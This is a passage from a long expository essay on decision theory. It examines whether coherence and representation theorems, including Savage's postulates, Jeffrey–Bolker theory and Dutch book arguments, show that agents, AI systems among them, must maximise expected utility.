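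Broome used the problem against a popular view of rationality. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), he describes a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational, even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. A moderate Humean agrees, but believes that some patterns of preferences are irrational. Most people who use the word "coherent" are moderate Humeans, since they want to criticise the diner's circular preferences without criticising his taste in toppings.

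Broome argued that this position is unstable. To stop the diner from splitting onion into two outcomes, we have to say it would be irrational for him to prefer one to the other. That is a judgement about a single preference, which a Humean isn't supposed to make. Broome's own solution was to accept such judgements and treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Maurice can then split staying at home into two outcomes if cowardice is a good reason to care about the difference, but the diner can't split onion.

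Some philosophers defend the Humean by replying that decision theory takes the description of outcomes as given. It assumes that the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about and tests only whether the preferences among them are consistent. If the diner really doesn't care what else was on offer, his circular preferences are inconsistent by his own standards, and nobody has to call any one of them irrational.

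This is a good answer for a person judging himself, and it works fairly well for a person we can question. We can ask the diner whether the rejected topping mattered to him and, if he says no, judge his choices accordingly. This answer doesn't help with a rat or a program that can't respond to such questions, because the observer still has to supply the description.

Replying to Ngo, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes on decision theory, suggested a way to choose descriptions that relies on neither the agent's own account nor a theory of good reasons. He proposed treating trajectories as the same outcome whenever no optimisation process in the part of the universe we can reach is likely to distinguish between them. Such processes include people, animals and anything else that steers the world towards some results over others. Nobody is likely to care which random pattern a robot twitches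 in, so trajectories that differ only in that pattern count as the same outcome. No utility function can then rank the robot's actual pattern above the others, so Shah's construction fails.

Dai's rule lets us call some behaviour incoherent. If an agent wants money but pays a dollar to swap one random pattern for another, it has made a bad trade, and we can't explain the trade by saying the agent prefers the new pattern. But the twitching robot still isn't incoherent. Its actual pattern and the alternatives now have the same utility, so it can produce any of them. The circular trip is also still open to dispute. Plenty of people care about going somewhere and coming back, and we would have to know that the traveller isn't one of them before calling him incoherent.

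Dai wasn't sure what larger conclusion the repaired argument would support. Ngo answered that if we rely on facts about which goals we expect to find in the world, we might as well argue from those facts directly, and that the coherence theorems add little.

### Simplicity and error

A more common way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simpler one. Ronny Fernandez used this idea in a reply to Shah, agreeing that the twitching robot maximises a utility function but saying he thought this was a bad description of it. A computer program could predict the robot's behaviour by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the entire world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement whose consequences match the ones that actually follow. The second program is far longer and predicts no better.

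A chess program is different, because it is usually much easier to predict its next move by asking what move we would make to win than by working through its source code by hand. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Which way is best can depend on who is predicting and what they know. If we judge this by simplicity, measured as the length of the shortest program, it also depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount.

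Shah replied that people with no technical training often find it easiest to think of their laptops as wanting things, and that they are right not to fear that their laptops will take over the world. On his view, whether a system meets the definition can depend as much on the observer's ignorance as on the machine. This weakens the use of the definition to argue that AI is dangerous. The objection matters less if the definition is only meant to separate chess programs from twitching robots, because a system can have goals and still be harmless, as a mouse is.

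*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a formal measure of goal-directedness along similar lines, which MacDermott and colleagues developed in 2024. They represent a situation as a causal model, a diagram of variables that affect one another, in which some variables are decisions. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a given utility function to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function. This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, but the observer still has to choose the variables and the utility function, or range of functions, to test.

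Preferring simple explanations is less helpful when agents make mistakes. Everything so far has assumed that the agent does what best satisfies its preferences, but real agents often don't. When a beginner loses his queen at chess, he may have wanted to win and overlooked a threat, or he may have wanted to lose and given it up deliberately. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle such questions, even when combined with a preference for simplicity.

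"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function, which represents its preferences, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A perfect planner does whatever earns the most reward, while a human planner forgets things, gives in to temptation and misjudges risks. We can observe at most the resulting policy, and for any reward function, some planner would produce that same policy. So even if we knew what an agent would do in every situation, we couldn't determine its preferences from that alone.

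Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit, so the true one can't be much simpler than they are. In one, the planner is perfect and the reward function rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does, as in Shah's construction. In another, the planner ignores rewards and just carries out the policy, so the agent has no preferences that affect its behaviour. Either takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the policy. Every explanation also has a mirror image, in which the agent wants the opposite and its planner is bad in exactly the opposite way. For example, the beginner would play the same game if both his wish to win and the way he acts on his wishes were reversed.

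The explanation we would give of a person's behaviour is likely to be more complicated than these, because it has to contain enough information both to produce the policy and to identify which parts of it are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need further assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that we can't get those assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

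Their result complicates Fernandez's proposal without refuting it. Supposing that a chess program wants to win can help predict its moves, even if a perverse explanation would predict the same ones. But the observer can't claim to have discovered the program's preferences from its moves. The result also makes it harder to be confident that an agent is incoherent. An observer who sees the traveller go round in a circle could conclude that the traveller's preferences are circular, or that they are coherent and the traveller misread the map.

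### Looking inside the agent

If behaviour alone can't settle what an agent prefers, one might look at the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Grace used the two parked cars to make this point. Grace also gives an example closer to software. An assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that includes morning classes. Finally, it accepts a $1 weekly discount in return for using the gym only in the evenings.

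The user ends up paying $6 a week for morning classes he can't attend, when he could have had the ordinary membership for $5. This behaviour alone doesn't show that the program is incoherent, since it may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or it may simply enjoy agreeing to things. But if the program internally just wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these against one another differently in each comparison, then it is incoherent, even though its behaviour could be explained in other ways. Grace argues that it then has a reason to change.

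Shah accepted part of this in his reply to Grace, writing that the argument from coherence works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably fairly simple. He objected to attempts to prove that an intelligent machine must care about anything at all. He doubted, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 could accurately be said to care about things.

Ngo was less satisfied. He thought Grace was right that coherence must involve something inside the agent, but that neither she nor anyone else had explained what. In a footnote, Grace suggests that an internal feature might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies. He said he didn't know what people meant when they claimed that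 real agents with goals have reason to become coherent, and he didn't think anyone else did either, though he did not say the claim was false.

Ngo compared expected utility to health points in video games. A character has a certain number of health points, loses some with each injury and dies when none are left. One could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better, but it wouldn't follow that real people have them. We wouldn't learn what to look for in a body by insisting that we must have something like health points because enough damage kills us, or by defining them as an internal tendency to die in a range of circumstances. Ngo thought that replacing "goal-directed" with "maximises expected utility" made a confused idea look precise, as replacing "health" with "health points" would.

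Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, liked the comparison but drew a different lesson from it. In reply to Ngo, he asked readers to imagine a theorem showing that the best strategy for doctors deciding which patients to treat first involves giving each patient a number of health points. A patient who reaches zero very probably dies, and similar injuries take similar numbers of points from different patients, so a bullet in the thigh takes 5 points from anyone. Kokotajlo argued that such a theorem would be a great advance even if it left words like "damage" and "similar" undefined.

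Much of the appeal of Kokotajlo's theorem comes from the stipulation that similar injuries take away similar numbers of points. If a bullet wound takes 5 points from one patient, a doctor can predict the effect of a similar wound on the next. Shah's made-up utility functions don't allow such predictions, because each one only lists what the agent did. A utility function would have the same appeal if an observer could estimate it from some of an agent's choices and use it to predict others.

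Ngo granted that health points might help doctors set priorities, much as utilities help economists, but he thought they would do harm if engineers tried to design an artificial liver by giving it as many health points as possible. Building a liver requires understanding cells, tissues and metabolic pathways, which health points don't describe. Similarly, he thought that understanding or designing a mind's goals requires studying its concepts, instincts and desires, and that talk of utilities had distracted people from this.

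Adam Shimi, another researcher in the discussion, agreed with Ngo that a utility function that merely encodes one trajectory doesn't look like a goal. But he thought we might use facts about how minds work to decide which utility functions to take seriously, and that maximising one of those could capture most of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Ngo replied that the main project of early AI research had been to translate the concepts inside a mind into mathematics, and that it had "failed badly". He said the comparison was loose and he didn't regard it as decisive, but suggested that anyone making a new attempt should be able to explain what the earlier researchers had done wrong.

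## Savage's theorem: probabilities derived from choices among acts

The traveller who kept expecting a stranger to hand him $1,000 looked incoherent only to an observer who misjudged his beliefs. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can't prevent this mistake, because it applies only once someone has supplied the agent's probabilities. An observer would do better to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices too. If a man would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than if a coin lands heads, he presumably thinks rain is more likely than not.

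The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed inferring both beliefs and desires from choices like this one in 1926, but few people noticed. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea its standard form in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*.

### States, outcomes and acts

Savage explained his framework with the example of a cook making an omelette. Gaifman and Liu (2017) call the cook John in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left him to finish the omelette. There is a sixth egg, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to inspect it.

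| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |

The columns are states, ways the world might be that John doesn't control. The entries are outcomes. Each row is an act, which in Savage's theory is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The table contains no probabilities. An event is a set of states, so "it rains tomorrow" is the set of every state in which it rains tomorrow.

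The theorem takes as its inputs the states, the outcomes and the agent's preferences over all acts. "All" includes every way of filling in a row, not just the three rows John can choose from. If the preferences satisfy Savage's postulates, there is a probability function P over events and a utility function u over outcomes such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For an act f with finitely many possible outcomes, this is

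$$EU(f)=\sum_x P(\text{the states in which } f \text{ gives } x)\; u(x)$$

The converse also holds, so the postulates are an exact test, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are for lotteries. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences. The utilities are again fixed except for their zero and unit.

### The postulates

There are seven postulates. Savage begins by requiring the agent's preferences over acts to be complete and transitive, as in the older theorem.

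He then adds the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman deciding whether to buy a property shortly before an election. The businessman would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage thought he should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. Formally, when two acts give the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Suppose one ticket gives its holder a concert seat if it rains, another gives a museum pass if it rains, and both pay $10 if it stays dry. An agent that prefers the concert ticket must still prefer it when both tickets pay $500 on a dry day. The principle restricts preferences in much the same way as independence, but without mentioning probabilities.

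Two further postulates keep the agent's tastes separate from its beliefs. One requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way whatever event occurs, leaving aside events it treats as impossible. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun violates this postulate, unless the modeller redescribes the outcomes as something like "staying comfortable". The other requires that the choice of prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. If it would rather win $100 on rain than on fog, it must also rather win a holiday on rain than on fog.

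Savage also requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. If it were indifferent between all outcomes, its choices would fit any probability function.

The sixth postulate is a form of continuity. If the agent prefers act f to act g, then for any other outcome, however terrible, one can divide the states into finitely many events so small that substituting that outcome in any one of them, under either act, leaves the preference unchanged. As in the older theorem, a small enough chance of death can't outweigh the difference between $100 and $40. The last postulate covers acts with infinitely many possible outcomes. If f is at least as good as every outcome that g could give, f must be at least as good as g. Together the postulates imply that utility is bounded, so no series of outcomes can get better without limit.

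### From bets to numbers

The derivation first ranks events by how likely the agent judges them to be. An agent that prefers $100 to nothing judges event A more likely than event B if it would rather receive $100 if A happens, and nothing otherwise, than $100 if B happens, and nothing otherwise. By the postulate about prizes, any other two outcomes that the agent ranks differently would give the same order.

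This order behaves as one would expect of likelihoods. If an event C can't happen together with A or with B, then

$$A \text{ is more likely than } B \iff (A \text{ or } C) \text{ is more likely than } (B \text{ or } C)$$

A bet on "A or C" and a bet on "B or C" both pay $100 if C happens. By the sure-thing principle, we can change this shared $100 to nothing without affecting the agent's preference, which leaves a bet on A and a bet on B.

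Ordering events by likelihood doesn't by itself give them probabilities, and some orders fit no probability function. In 1959 Charles Kraft and two colleagues found such an order, over the events that can be formed from just five states, that satisfies all these conditions. When a probability function does fit an order, many others usually fit it too. John may prefer the saucer to the bowl whether he thinks the egg is quite likely or fairly unlikely to be rotten, depending on how much he minds washing up.

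Savage's solution was to compare each event with a large number of equally likely ones. Suppose someone will draw one ticket from a box of 100, and the agent doesn't care which ticket its prize depends on. This indifference implies that the agent considers the tickets equally likely. Exactly one will be drawn, so the agent's probability for each must be 1/100.

Now offer the agent $100 if it rains tomorrow or $100 if the draw produces one of the first k tickets. At k = 0 it takes the rain bet, and at k = 100 it takes the tickets. Suppose it prefers the rain bet to 62 tickets but prefers 63 tickets to the rain bet. Then

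$$\frac{62}{100} < P(\text{rain}) < \frac{63}{100}$$

Whatever the agent believes about rain, its probability for rain lies between k/100 and (k + 1)/100 for some k. With 1,000 tickets, the same procedure might place it between 0.627 and 0.628. As the number of tickets grows, the range narrows to a single number.

The continuity postulate takes the place of tickets by guaranteeing that one can divide the states as finely as the comparison requires. Savage split an event into two nearly equal parts and a small remainder, then kept splitting the remainder in the same way, so that each remainder was at most half as large as the one before. After infinitely many steps he had two parts of effectively equal likelihood. He then split these to get four, then eight, and so on.

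This method requires the agent to have preferences about bets on events that can be described only by combining infinitely many others. Savage admitted that the requirement was peculiar, since he didn't think a rational person needed to be a professional mathematician, but he saw no way to avoid it. Gaifman and Liu avoid it by keeping many small remainders and dealing with them all together, which gives a large number of nearly equal parts, enough to fix the probability. Their version still needs infinitely many states, but only as many as there are whole numbers, whereas Savage's needs at least as many as there are points on a line.

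Once every event has a probability, a bet on rain works like a lottery with about a 62.7% chance of paying. Savage could then construct utilities in nearly the same way as von Neumann and Morgenstern. If the agent is indifferent between $40 for certain and a bet that pays $100 on 60 of the 100 tickets, then $40 again has a utility of 0.6.

An observer can test the agent by offering it a choice between $40 and the bet on rain. From the two comparisons above, he can predict that it will take the bet, because the bet is worth 0.627 and the $40 only 0.6. If it takes the $40 instead, its preferences form a circle. It prefers $40 to the rain bet, the rain bet to 62 tickets, and 62 tickets to 60, but it regards 60 tickets as equal to $40.

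In ordinary life people reason in the other direction. As Gaifman and Liu point out, John forms his preference by thinking about how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much each result would bother him. The preferences the theorem starts from are therefore partly a product of the beliefs it recovers, though this isn't an objection to the theorem. The theorem also concerns an idealised agent. Savage gave it unlimited powers of deduction, so it knows the answer to every decidable mathematical question.

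### Acts that nobody could perform

To compare $40 with a bet, Savage needs an act that gives $40 in every state. An act that gives the same outcome in every state is called a constant act, and his proof requires one for every outcome. This requirement seems harmless for money but is a problem for omelettes. One of John's outcomes is a good six-egg omelette, and the corresponding constant act must produce it even if the sixth egg is rotten.

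John can imagine a miracle that would do this, but he has to compare it seriously with throwing the egg away, as if it were another option in the kitchen. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in one of Savage's examples, in which someone buys a tennis racket instead of a bathing suit and her friends then go swimming. The theory requires her to consider an act whose outcome is a refreshing swim with her friends in the same state in which she is sitting on the beach holding a racket.

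They show that two constant acts are enough if the agent isn't indifferent between them and we only want to rank acts with finitely many possible outcomes. The two acts could be getting $100 and getting nothing, so the agent would never have to evaluate a miraculous omelette. They think this covers every real decision, since people choose from finitely many options with finitely many results.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, argues that the problem goes deeper. If a state is supposed to settle everything relevant to the choice, it should specify what each available action would lead to. Suppose someone can own a firm or not own it, and either action may yield $100 or nothing. There are then four states:

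| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

An act assigns $100 or nothing to each of the four states, so there are 16 acts. But both actions yield $100 in state 1, so no possible act yields nothing there, and no possible act yields $100 in state 4. This leaves only four possible acts. The other 12, including both constant acts, contradict the description of at least one state. Adding more actions or outcomes doesn't help, because it also adds more states.

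Schipper considers three responses and finds all of them unsatisfactory. We could keep only the states in which every outcome is possible, here states 2 and 3, but that assumes the agent gives the others no weight. We could keep all the states and drop the impossible acts, but then we learn much less about the agent's beliefs from its preferences among the remaining four, and nothing about how likely it thinks states 1 and 4 are, since its choice makes no difference there. Or we could keep the impossible acts and ask the agent about them. People do sometimes sign contracts with contradictory terms, but it is unclear how an experimenter would offer one and pay out on it.

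Savage took the last option. In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to him that the theory allowed nonsensical acts, such as getting sunshine if it rains and rain if it doesn't. Savage replied that he found such acts fanciful but not nonsensical, and that he was "prepared to live with them until something better comes along". Schipper thinks nothing better had come along 45 years later. He also sees a problem for the claim that the theory rests on observed choices, since no one can observe a choice between acts that can't exist. An observer studying a rat has even less evidence than Savage did, because he can't ask the rat to imagine such acts.

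### Small worlds

John's table has two states, although many other things could affect his breakfast, such as the gas running out or guests arriving. Savage acknowledged that a person who took everything into account would have to choose a single plan for their whole life, which he considered absurd. His theory therefore applies to what he called small worlds, which leave out distinctions that don't seem to matter for the decision.

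Someone has to decide what a small world leaves out, and that choice affects outcomes as well as states. A six-egg omelette is an outcome only if we ignore the guests. Once we include them, its value depends on whether they come, so in the larger world it is an act. Savage recognised that a small world might satisfy all his postulates and still yield different probabilities from the larger world around it.

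The choice of states can also determine whether an agent counts as coherent. The best-known evidence against the sure-thing principle comes from a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Bet A pays $100 on red, B on green, C on red or blue, and D on green or blue. Many people prefer A to B, because they know how many balls are red, and D to C, because they know that 60 balls are green or blue.

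This violates the principle. The two pairs differ only in that A and B both pay nothing on blue, while C and D both pay $100, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Schipper shows how little it takes to reverse the verdict. Suppose a participant doesn't entirely trust the experimenter, and gives a small probability to a fourth state in which A and D pay but B and C don't. We can picture this state as one brown ball added to 30 of each other colour:

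| Bet | Red (30) | Green (30) | Blue (30) | Brown (1) | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | $100 | About $34 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 | About $33 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 | About $66 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | About $67 |

The participant who prefers A to B and D to C is now maximising expected utility. The brown ball probably isn't the explanation, since people who choose this way usually say they dislike betting on unknown odds, but their choices alone don't exclude it. Schipper warns analysts to expect to be badly wrong sometimes about which axioms an agent satisfies, unless they would bet everything they own on the agent picturing the problem exactly as they do. Choosing which states to list is therefore a counterpart to Ngo's problem of deciding which world-states count as the same.

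### When the value of a prize depends on the state

Aumann raised another difficulty in the same letter. A man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and he thinks her chances of survival are even. Someone offers him a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a coin lands heads. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because if she dies the money will mean little to him. An observer who applied Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

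Savage replied that one could imagine the lady dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health. In other words, the outcome should include her health, and the husband should evaluate it separately from the operation. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Savage also said that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of difficulties with outcomes whose value depends on the state.

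A little arithmetic shows how general the problem is. Suppose one agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and assigns utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1 to nothing, $40 and $100, whatever the weather. A second agent gives rain a probability of 0.8. It values money less than the first agent does when it rains and more when it's dry, so its utilities are the first agent's multiplied by 0.625 for rain and by 2.5 for dry weather.

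| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First agent: utility of $40 and of $100 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.6 and 1 |
| Second agent: probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Second agent: utility of $40 and of $100 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 1.5 and 2.5 |

A bet of $100 on rain is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the first agent and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 to the second. A bet of $100 on dry weather is also worth 0.5 to both, since 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Receiving $40 whether or not it rains is worth 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 to both. They will agree about every act, although the first thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and the second thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather.

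Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. Let p be the probabilities in one description of the agent and q any others that give every state some chance. Then

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is a utility that depends on the state. An agent's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so an observer can raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing any predicted choice.

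The two postulates that seem to separate tastes from beliefs don't prevent this. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number leaves the agent's ranking of outcomes in that state unchanged. Both agents also have the same preferences, so either both satisfy the postulates or neither does. Savage's probability function is unique only among descriptions in which each outcome has the same utility in every state. The economist Edi Karni calls this restriction a convention, because it doesn't affect what the agent chooses.

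Even the choice of currency can change the probabilities an observer infers. Suppose a crown will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it's dry, and the agent is indifferent between receiving a given sum in dollars if it rains and receiving the same sum if it's dry. An observer who pays in dollars will conclude that rain and dry weather are equally likely. One who pays in crowns will find the agent indifferent between two crowns if it rains and one crown if it's dry, since each is worth two dollars. If he assumes that a crown is equally valuable in either case, and the sums are small, he will conclude that dry weather is twice as likely as rain.

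None of this matters for predicting the agent's choices, and one possible reply is to accept the convention. But people often want to separate beliefs from tastes. A patient deciding about an operation wants to combine the doctor's probabilities with his own utilities, and he can't if the doctor's choices reveal only a mixture of the doctor's probabilities and utilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, offered axioms within Savage's framework for agents whose utilities depend on events, and the probabilities in their representation aren't unique.

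Some theorists look for evidence beyond choices. Karni and Schmeidler later proposed using what people say about their beliefs. The decision analyst Robert Nau concluded that a person's true probabilities make sense only if we take them as given and learn them from unsupported verbal reports. This may work for the husband in Aumann's example, but it gives up on recovering beliefs from behaviour alone.

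The economist Jacques Drèze had already suggested another answer in 1961. He considered agents that can influence which state occurs, such as a runner who bets on her own race. Suppose that trying harder costs her nothing. If a bet pays when she wins, her chance of winning is 0.6, and if it pays when she loses, she eases off and the chance falls to 0.4. In the weather example, the multipliers 0.625 and 2.5 worked because dividing the old probabilities by them gave new ones that still added up to 1 (0.5/0.625 + 0.5/2.5 = 0.8 + 0.2). For the runner, multipliers m for winning and n for losing have to pass this test twice:

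$$\frac{0.6}{m}+\frac{0.4}{n}=1,\qquad \frac{0.4}{m}+\frac{0.6}{n}=1$$

Only m = n = 1 satisfies both equations, so her probabilities are fixed. Drèze concluded, paradoxically, that one can define an event's probability precisely only for a person who chooses that probability.

Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary, because the same reasoning applies to some agents that don't maximise expected utility. For example, a cautious agent might think the chance of rain could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and judge every act by the worst of these possibilities. It uses 0.4 to evaluate a bet on rain and 0.6 to evaluate a bet against it. This produces two equations of the same kind, and again the multipliers must be 1. Baccelli points out that the argument, like Drèze's, has to assume that utility depends on the state in the same way for every act, which choices can't confirm. Under that assumption,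 an observer limited to choices can identify the beliefs of some agents that fail Savage's test, but the beliefs of ordinary expected-utility maximisers, which pass it, remain hidden.

### Putting beliefs and desires on the same propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided constant acts by dropping the separation between states, outcomes and acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965) he treated all three as propositions, which may be true or false, such as "It rains", "John eats a six-egg omelette" and "John throws the egg away". The agent gives each proposition a probability and a desirability, which is how much the agent would welcome learning that the proposition is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in 1966.

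The two quantities have to fit together. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is:

$$D(A \text{ or } B)=\frac{P(A)\,D(A)+P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and its desirability is an average over the ways it might turn out. Nobody has to consider getting a six-egg omelette from a rotten egg, because the proposition that John eats a six-egg omelette already excludes that case. But an act is then judged by how good it would be to learn that it had been done. Critics object that an agent might do something only because it would be a sign of good fortune, even though it would not bring the good fortune about.

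The other price is uniqueness. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, so that learning nothing has a desirability of 0. We can replace every probability and desirability as follows:

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,\bigl(1+cD(X)\bigr),\qquad D'(X)=\frac{D(X)}{1+cD(X)}$$

With c = 0.2, rain now has a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of about 0.83, while dry weather has a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of −1.25. The new numbers satisfy the averaging rule and rank all propositions as before, provided that 1 + cD(X) is always positive. The agent's preferences therefore don't even determine whether it thinks rain is more likely than dry weather. Preferences alone remove this ambiguity only if desirability has no upper or lower limit. The philosopher James Joyce proposed removing it by also taking as input the agent's judgments about which propositions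 are more likely.

Savage's theorem seems to do better here because it assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Jeffrey and Bolker don't assume this, so the indeterminacy is explicit in their theory.

Their theory also doesn't require complete descriptions of the world. Bolker's theorem assumes that one can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so there is no most detailed level. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses this feature to model agents that refine their values, splitting coarse propositions into finer ones as they come to understand a decision better.

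Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, develops the point further in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against a view he calls reductive utility, on which an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences come from a computable function that assigns each configuration a number. If the agent cares about beauty, this function must somehow detect beauty in an arrangement of particles. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. On Jeffrey and Bolker's approach, an agent can have beliefs and preferences directly about tables and chairs, without having to evaluate a whole universe.

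He illustrates the difference with a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute the value of an arbitrary complete history, because after any number of days without a press, the agent might still press it later. But an agent can keep an estimate of the value. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. At the start its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to ⅓ and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are ⅕ and −6. Such an agent would press the button at once, without ever having to calculate the utility of an infinite history.

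A reviewer of the essay was not persuaded that this works in general. Suppose that at the beginning of time someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the chance of any particular finite run of days, but no algorithm can compute the chance that the button is ever pressed, so the agent cannot compute its estimate either. The reviewer agreed that defining preferences over microscopic physics is a problem, especially for an agent whose understanding of physics may change, but thought Demski would need to explain what language the propositions are in and how the agent should revise their desirabilities as it learns.

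Demski had suggested that the theory of logical induction could supply the rules for revision. It lets an agent update its expectations however it likes, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit with bets. He later admitted, in a comment on his essay, that he had set up a false dichotomy by conflating three claims. An agent can assign beliefs directly to events without first defining them over complete worlds, and it can do the same with utilities. If it does so with utilities, it is less strange that the function on worlds that would justify them might be uncomputable.

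## Dutch books and the complete class theorem: probabilities derived from avoiding sure loss

Savage's theorem does not apply to someone who violates one of its postulates, but we cannot conclude from this that they will be worse off. People who rely on Dutch books or Wald's complete class theorem start from losses instead, and argue that an agent can avoid a certain kind of loss only by treating its uncertainty as a probability.

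### The bookmaker's guaranteed profit

Suppose an agent will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and $0.70 for another that pays $1 if it lands tails. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.30 whichever way the coin lands. These two bets are a Dutch book, and the bookmaker can arrange them without having any opinion about the coin.

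Prices that add up to less than $1 also guarantee a loss if the agent is willing to sell at them. If it sells the heads ticket for $0.40 and the tails ticket for $0.50, the bookmaker buys both for $0.90 and collects $1 however the coin lands.

Breaking other rules of probability also exposes an agent to a Dutch book. Suppose an agent values a ticket that pays $1 if Ann wins an election at $0.30, the same ticket on Bob at $0.30, and a ticket that pays $1 if either wins at $0.50. The bookmaker sells the agent the two single tickets for $0.60 and buys the joint ticket from it for $0.50. If Ann or Bob wins, the agent collects $1 and pays out $1. If a third candidate wins, no ticket pays, so the agent loses $0.10 whoever wins.

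The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for bets with a stake S, which the buyer receives if the proposition is true, and a price qS. The number q is the betting quotient, so a ticket that costs $0.60 and pays $1 has a quotient of 0.6. De Finetti showed that if an agent's quotients break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss to one side. The laws are that no quotient is negative, that a certainty has a quotient of 1, and that when two propositions can't both be true, the quotient for "one or the other is true" is the sum of their quotients.

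This would be a poor reason to obey the laws if obedient agents were equally exposed. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that they aren't: if the quotients obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss. The proof is short. By the agent's own probabilities, the average gain from any one of these bets is

$$q\,(S-qS)+(1-q)(-qS)=0$$

The average gain from several bets together is therefore also zero, which would be impossible if together they lost money in every case.

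De Finetti called beliefs "coherent" if they are safe from Dutch books. His term applies only to beliefs, so an agent could have coherent probabilities for every election and still have circular preferences among pizzas.

### What the bets assume

The argument treats a degree of belief as the price at which the agent will take either side of a bet, for whatever stake the other party names. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with a trader who quotes one price for buying and selling, but warns that nobody should do this in real life. A footnote explains that if a clever stranger is eager to buy your ticket on an event, you should suspect that the event is more likely than you thought.

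The argument also assumes that every dollar matters equally to the agent, whether won or lost, and that taking one bet doesn't affect what it will pay for the next. An agent that has just bought the heads ticket for $0.60 might take that into account and decline to pay $0.70 for tails.

The agent could also decline to bet at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is certain only if somebody places the bets and settles them. The agent might even profit from its bad prices, since a generous stranger could buy both coin tickets from it for $1.30, and it would gain $0.30 however the coin landed. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and notes that a parallel argument would lead to the conclusion that we ought to break the laws of probability. He repairs the Dutch book argument by assuming that agents accept bets they consider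 better than fair as well as fair ones. Agents with proper probabilities then accept sure gains too, so breaking the laws brings no special advantage.

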